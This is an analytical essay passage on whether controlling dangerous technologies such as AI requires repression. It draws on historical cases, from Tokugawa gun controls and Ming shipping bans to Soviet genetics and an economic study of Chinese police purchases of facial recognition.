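Whether a control makes repression more likely depends on whom it covers and who is exempt.

| Policy | Danger from the technology | Danger of lasting repression |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and license a few large developers | Falls, at least for some years | Changes little if courts and voters can check the inspectors |
| Watch everyone who could develop or misuse it | Falls further if the system works | Rises sharply |
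| Ban private development but let the state continue in secret | May not fall | Rises, because the state gains exclusive control |
| Leave it unrestricted | Rises if dangerous versions spread | May rise later, after an attack or if one developer becomes dominant |

The conflict is sharpest for a technology that one person could make from ordinary materials and use to kill millions. More surveillance would reduce the chance of an attack but give the authorities more power over everyone. Anyone who regards mass death and permanent tyranny as equally bad should accept a control only if it reduces the first risk by more than it increases the second. Universal monitoring would fail this test if, for example, it cut the chance of mass death from 10 to 4 per cent but raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 5 to 12 per cent.

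Limits on who may train and use the most powerful AI systems might reduce both the danger from the technology and the risk of repression. AI can help a government watch its citizens and replace officials who might refuse its orders, so restricting access could make repression harder. But the limits would have to apply to the government's own projects too.

Before a dangerous AI model exists, a government can control its development by inspecting the few companies able to train it. Once one of them has published the model's weights, the government would have to watch everyone who might have a copy. Someone who fears a repressive state more than the technology could therefore support early limits on those companies.

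## States that suppressed technologies and states that sponsored them

Joy and Kurzweil predicted what a government would have to do to stop a technology. Some rulers have tried to stop technologies, and others have sponsored them without waiting for a market. In this section, "competition" means rivalry between states, except in the part on Chinese police contracts, where private firms also compete for customers.

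### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known story of a country giving up a technology comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. According to Kirkus Reviews (1979), the gun had beaten the sword in Japan by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese gave up guns for over 200 years. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *a giant step back* (1979) reports that Perrin took this as proof that people can control technology, contrary to the theory that they will inevitably use whatever they invent.

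Historians of Japan reject the claim that the country gave up guns. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) summarizes their findings from village and domain records. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who was unifying the country, ordered villagers to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. But officials cared mainly about swords, because carrying them distinguished warriors from everyone else. Villagers kept guns to shoot the boars and deer that ate their crops. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, according to a survey by the lord. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200.

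The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867, restricted who could make guns and how people could use them. From 1607 the gunsmiths of Nagahama, a main centre of gun-making, had to report to the government before selling a gun, and could not move to another province or share their methods. The government later paid them a stipend whether they made guns or not, to keep them from seeking unauthorised customers. In 1610 it threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Later in the century it introduced gun licences for hunting and for scaring animals away from crops. Villages enforced many of the controls day to day, and one took a gun from a man it judged selfish.

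The shoguns also ended the wars that had created most of the demand for guns. Each lord had to travel regularly to the capital, at great expense, and leave his wife and heir there, effectively as hostages. Few lords could have afforded an army, and none could easily have raised one in secret. Output at Sakai, another gunmaking centre, fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to a few hundred a year at most by about 1700. The blogger lupusyonderboy (2021), in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes the historian Conrad Totman's explanation: "Guns went out of style because war ended."

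Old guns remained common in Japan, and by one estimate 150,000 to 200,000 were in circulation. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes them as a domesticated, ordinary part of life in the period. But the guns stopped improving. The Japanese knew about the flintlock, which makes its own spark, from 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721. Japanese gunsmiths still went on making matchlocks, which need a burning cord and which European armies had discarded by about 1700. The gunsmiths' main lawful customers were farmers with no reason to pay for a better weapon and lords who wanted decorated guns for ceremonies.

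The controls weakened in the 1840s, when armed gangs were troubling the countryside. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate had to let the lords rearm, and some of those lords overthrew it in 1868.

The Tokugawa held back the development of guns for about two centuries, using hostages, threats of collective punishment and tight limits on foreign trade, but they did not take a useful tool away from people who wanted it. These methods are evidence for Kurzweil's view that stopping a technology takes repression, though the licences on farmers' guns were closer to ordinary regulation. A reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine doubted that the example of a closed feudal society in a long peace could establish Perrin's general claim, and the doubt applies equally to the narrower one.

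### The Ming limits on ocean shipping

The first emperor of China's Ming dynasty banned private overseas trade in 1371, partly because of piracy, but the state could still send out its own ships. Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions, some of which reached East Africa. The first carried about 27,000 men. Then the court stopped paying for them. They were costly, the main military threat came from the Mongols in the north, and many officials disliked the palace eunuchs who ran the fleets. The rebuilt Grand Canal could also carry grain to the north instead of sending it by sea.

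The expeditions ended because the government decided to stop paying for them. The emperor was their only customer, and no merchant could have afforded to continue them. Private trade was much harder to stop because it could be very profitable. The government punished offenders severely and limited the size of ships, and by about 1500 building a ship with more than two masts was reportedly a capital crime. Merchants smuggled anyway, often with the help of local officials and landowners. Violence along the coast peaked in the 1550s, and in 1567 the government gave up the general ban and began to license private voyages from a port in Fujian.

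The ban was law for almost 200 years, but even a repressive state with the death penalty could not fully enforce it. Ships were easy to see, but the coast was long and many of the people guarding it gained from the trade. A government that wants to stop a profitable technology therefore needs officials who will not profit from it, and this condition tends to be taken for granted in the argument about repression.

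### Whether Europe's divisions protected inventors

China's expeditions all stopped at once because one court controlled them. The historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe became rich partly because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire, so no single ruler could make such a decision for the whole continent. Mokyr adds that Europe's scholars formed one community even though its governments were divided. They wrote to one another across borders, largely in Latin, and could move when a ruler turned against them, so a prince who silenced talented people risked losing them to a neighbour.

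In 1633 the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo for defending the view that the earth moves, confined him to his house and banned his works. His last and most important book on mechanics came out five years later in Leiden, in the Protestant Dutch Republic, where the Inquisition had no power.

Denis Papin, a French Protestant, was working abroad in 1685 when Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship, and could not safely return. In 1690, as a professor in the German town of Marburg, he described a small device in which steam condensed under a piston and air pressure pushed the piston down. The first practical steam engines used the same principle about twenty years later.

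A new idea also has more chances of support where several rulers decide independently. If each ruler has a 20 per cent chance of backing a proposal, the chance that at least one of five will back it is 67 per cent. Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal before the rulers of Spain paid for his voyage in 1492. Having several rulers also makes a ban harder to maintain, since all of them must join it.

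The calculation assumes that rulers decide independently, but they did not always do so. In 1553 the physician Michael Servetus, who had described how blood passes through the lungs, escaped from a French prison where Catholic authorities were holding him for heresy. He went to Geneva, where the Protestant government burned him to death for the same offence.

Rivalry between states has also done terrible harm. The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) killed perhaps a fifth of the people in the German lands, and borders and tolls kept markets small. Division is also not enough by itself. India had many competing states in the eighteenth century and did not industrialise, which suggests that Mokyr's shared community of scholars, or something else about Europe, mattered too. Under the Song dynasty, China invented movable-type printing and began using the magnetic compass for navigation. Defenders of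 the rivalry thesis answer that the Song faced powerful rival states on their northern border.

Morillo's *Guns and Government* (1995) treats sixteenth-century Europe and Japan as a "virtual historical experiment" for testing whether gunpowder weapons caused the great changes in warfare that followed their arrival in each. The same two cases also bear on whether rivalry speeds up technology. Japan's lords adopted guns very fast while they were at war. Smiths were copying Portuguese matchlocks within about two years of their arrival in 1543, and gunners made up around 30 per cent of Japanese armies by the 1590s. Improvement stopped once the Tokugawa family controlled the country, while Europe's states went on fighting and their guns went on improving. However, the Tokugawa also restricted foreign contact, so this comparison alone cannot show how much of the difference was due to unity and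 how much to isolation.

Even if the thesis is right, it concerns states, not firms. A ruler who feared a neighbour could pay for inventions directly or give one company a monopoly. Europe's history therefore gives little direct support to the claim that competition for profit speeds up technology.

### A weapon with one customer

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how fast a state can develop a technology without a market. The United States Army took charge of the work in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb less than three years later, in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, roughly 1 per cent of annual American output at the time, and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. Companies did much of the building, but not mainly for profit. DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium in return for its costs and a fee of one dollar.

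The army also had an advantage over rival firms, which have reason to hide their results from one another. It funded several methods of separating uranium at once, along with plutonium production, and its managers could compare the results. In 1944 tests showed that the simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium, and within weeks the Los Alamos laboratory reorganised around a different design that some of its staff had already been studying.

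The Manhattan Project was still driven partly by rivalry, since American leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Persecution in Europe also supplied some of the project's best scientists, much as the fragmentation thesis would predict. Hans Bethe lost his university post in Germany in 1933 because his mother was Jewish, and ten years later he led the theoretical work at Los Alamos.

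The Manhattan Project is a favourable example of state sponsorship, remembered because it succeeded. Physicists already knew that uranium atoms could split and release energy, the goal was a single device, and the government would pay almost anything to get it. A state that wanted to develop a general technology, with uses nobody had yet imagined, would find it much harder to decide what to commission. The United States was also the only country with the bomb for just four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949 with help from stolen designs.

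### Soviet genetics and computing

The Soviet government that quickly copied the bomb also suppressed genetics. Trofim Lysenko, an agricultural scientist, rejected the theory of genes and claimed that crops could pass on changes they had acquired from their surroundings. He promised quick gains in harvests, and Stalin supported him. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In 1948 the Soviet agricultural academy declared Lysenko's doctrine correct, and the authorities then closed genetics laboratories, dismissed staff and withdrew textbooks.

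The official ban on genetics lasted about 16 years. Lysenko lost his protection when Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, and by then scientists elsewhere had worked out the structure of DNA and much of how it functions. Physicists helped undermine Lysenko. From 1958 the institute that had built the Soviet bomb gave some geneticists a place to work, and in 1964 the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke in the Academy of Sciences against electing one of his allies.

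Soviet physics escaped suppression. Some Soviet philosophers wanted to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as bourgeois, and organisers planned a conference for March 1949 where they could do so. The government cancelled it at short notice, a few months before the first Soviet nuclear test. Historians generally suspect that it did so because of the bomb.

The Soviet decision to follow an IBM design held back the country's computing more than official hostility to cybernetics did. Soviet writers attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a pseudoscience in the early 1950s. But the military needed fast calculation, and Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had a working computer by 1951. In the late 1960s the government decided to base its main line of computers on the IBM System/360, announced in 1964. The first Soviet versions came out in the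 early 1970s, at least six years after IBM's announcement.

The Soviet Union had a sensible reason to copy IBM's computers, since compatible machines could run the large amount of software already written for them. But that one decision took support away from many independent Soviet designs. In a market, some firms would probably have copied IBM while others tried something else. Western export controls and poor electronic components also held Soviet computing back, so it is hard to say how much harm the decision did.

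### Police contracts and facial recognition in China

Economists have measured a present-day case far more closely. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether repression in China helps private firms to develop AI. They combined three sets of records:

- 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, which a global database had extracted from news reports;
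- almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms;
- the new software that 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms had to register with a ministry.

They first checked whether police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents in a quarter, its public security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 of a contract, compared with an average of 1.7. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

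An economic change might cause both protests and police spending, so the researchers also used weather to estimate the effect of unrest. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether a protest happens on a given day, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, but should have little direct effect on police budgets. Using only the unrest that weather predicted, they found an effect nearly twice as large.

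Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison between places would have been misleading. The researchers therefore looked at the effect of weather that normally brings more unrest, and found that it was about a quarter smaller where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition from earlier purchases. Where the police also had more cameras, the reduction was at least half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. The result for facial recognition alone is the least certain in the study, since it is only weakly significant in the simplest version of the analysis.

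Finally, they followed firms before and after their first contract with a public security agency in a place that had just had above-average unrest.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the contract |
|---|---|
| All new software within two years | about 10 more products, an increase of 49% |
| Software for commercial customers | about 5 more products |
| Software for government | about 3.5 more products |
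| Chance of starting to export | 3 to 4 percentage points higher |

The commercial gain is surprising, and it likely arises because police contracts give firms both money and data. Firms can use the data, or what they learn from it, in other products. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. Firms that won contracts had not been producing software any faster beforehand, and the researchers found no sign that firms without contracts lost out.

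Beraja and colleagues compared these firms' exports, and in one test their software output, with those of firms that had won contracts from non-police bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. In the basic comparison, police contracts led to almost 10 more software products. After the researchers adjusted for firm and contract size, the difference fell to about 4 and was no longer statistically significant, though it remained significant when they used the weather to predict unrest. They consider the adjustment for size too strict, because a larger contract is one way police demand could help a firm. Even so, some of the effect may come from the amount of money rather than from its connection with repression.

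The study counts new products, which the researchers describe as mostly small inventions. It covers a single branch of AI and cannot show whether police demand drew talent away from other branches. The researchers also say that political repression is only part of the reason for China's success in AI.

*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), however, finds that authoritarian institutions still hinder innovation in general, because they block the flow of information and discourage researchers from exploring new ideas. It suggests that AI may be a partial exception, since the data a surveillance state collects are so useful for training.

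Firms still competed in this case. Thousands of private companies were making facial-recognition software, and only 14 per cent of them won a public security contract. The state acted as a large customer with its own purpose, as the American armed forces did when they paid for the early internet.

Even if only a repressive state could stop a profitable technology, it would not necessarily want to stop one that strengthened it. Stalin's government protected nuclear physics while it destroyed genetics, and China's police buy AI that helps them identify protesters. Anyone who hopes that an authoritarian government would restrain advanced AI has to explain why it would give up such a useful tool of control.

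### What so few cases can prove

The flintlock in Japan is a counterexample to the claim that no state can ever hold back a technology once people know how to make it. But neither this case nor the three suppressions together can show how often such attempts succeed.

| What the state restricted | Means | Years | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making guns and using them as weapons, Japan | Licences, hostages, collective punishment | about 1607 to the 1860s | Foreign warships and rebellious lords |
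| Private overseas trade, China | Severe punishment, limits on ships | 1371 to 1567 | Smuggling and coastal violence |
| Genetics, Soviet Union | Arrests, dismissals, closed laboratories | 1948 to 1964 | A change of leader and pressure from scientists |

All three bans ended, but this is only weak evidence that no ban lasts. If half of all such bans were permanent, three chosen at random would all have ended one time in eight. These three are also not a random sample. People remember a suppressed technology because somebody later wanted it back. Bans that collapsed within a year are easy to forget, and a ban that succeeded completely may have left no record, so the surviving examples could make suppression look either stronger or weaker than it was.

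These cases also cannot show that repression was necessary to stop a technology. To establish this, a historian would need examples of freer states that tried to stop equally profitable technologies and failed. Each government here was repressive, but by modern standards so was almost every government before 1800.

Each of the three governments also acted alone. While a government held a technology back, people in other countries kept using or improving it, and in Japan and the Soviet Union the gap with those countries helped to end the restriction. None of these cases shows how a limit would work if the leading states adopted it together.
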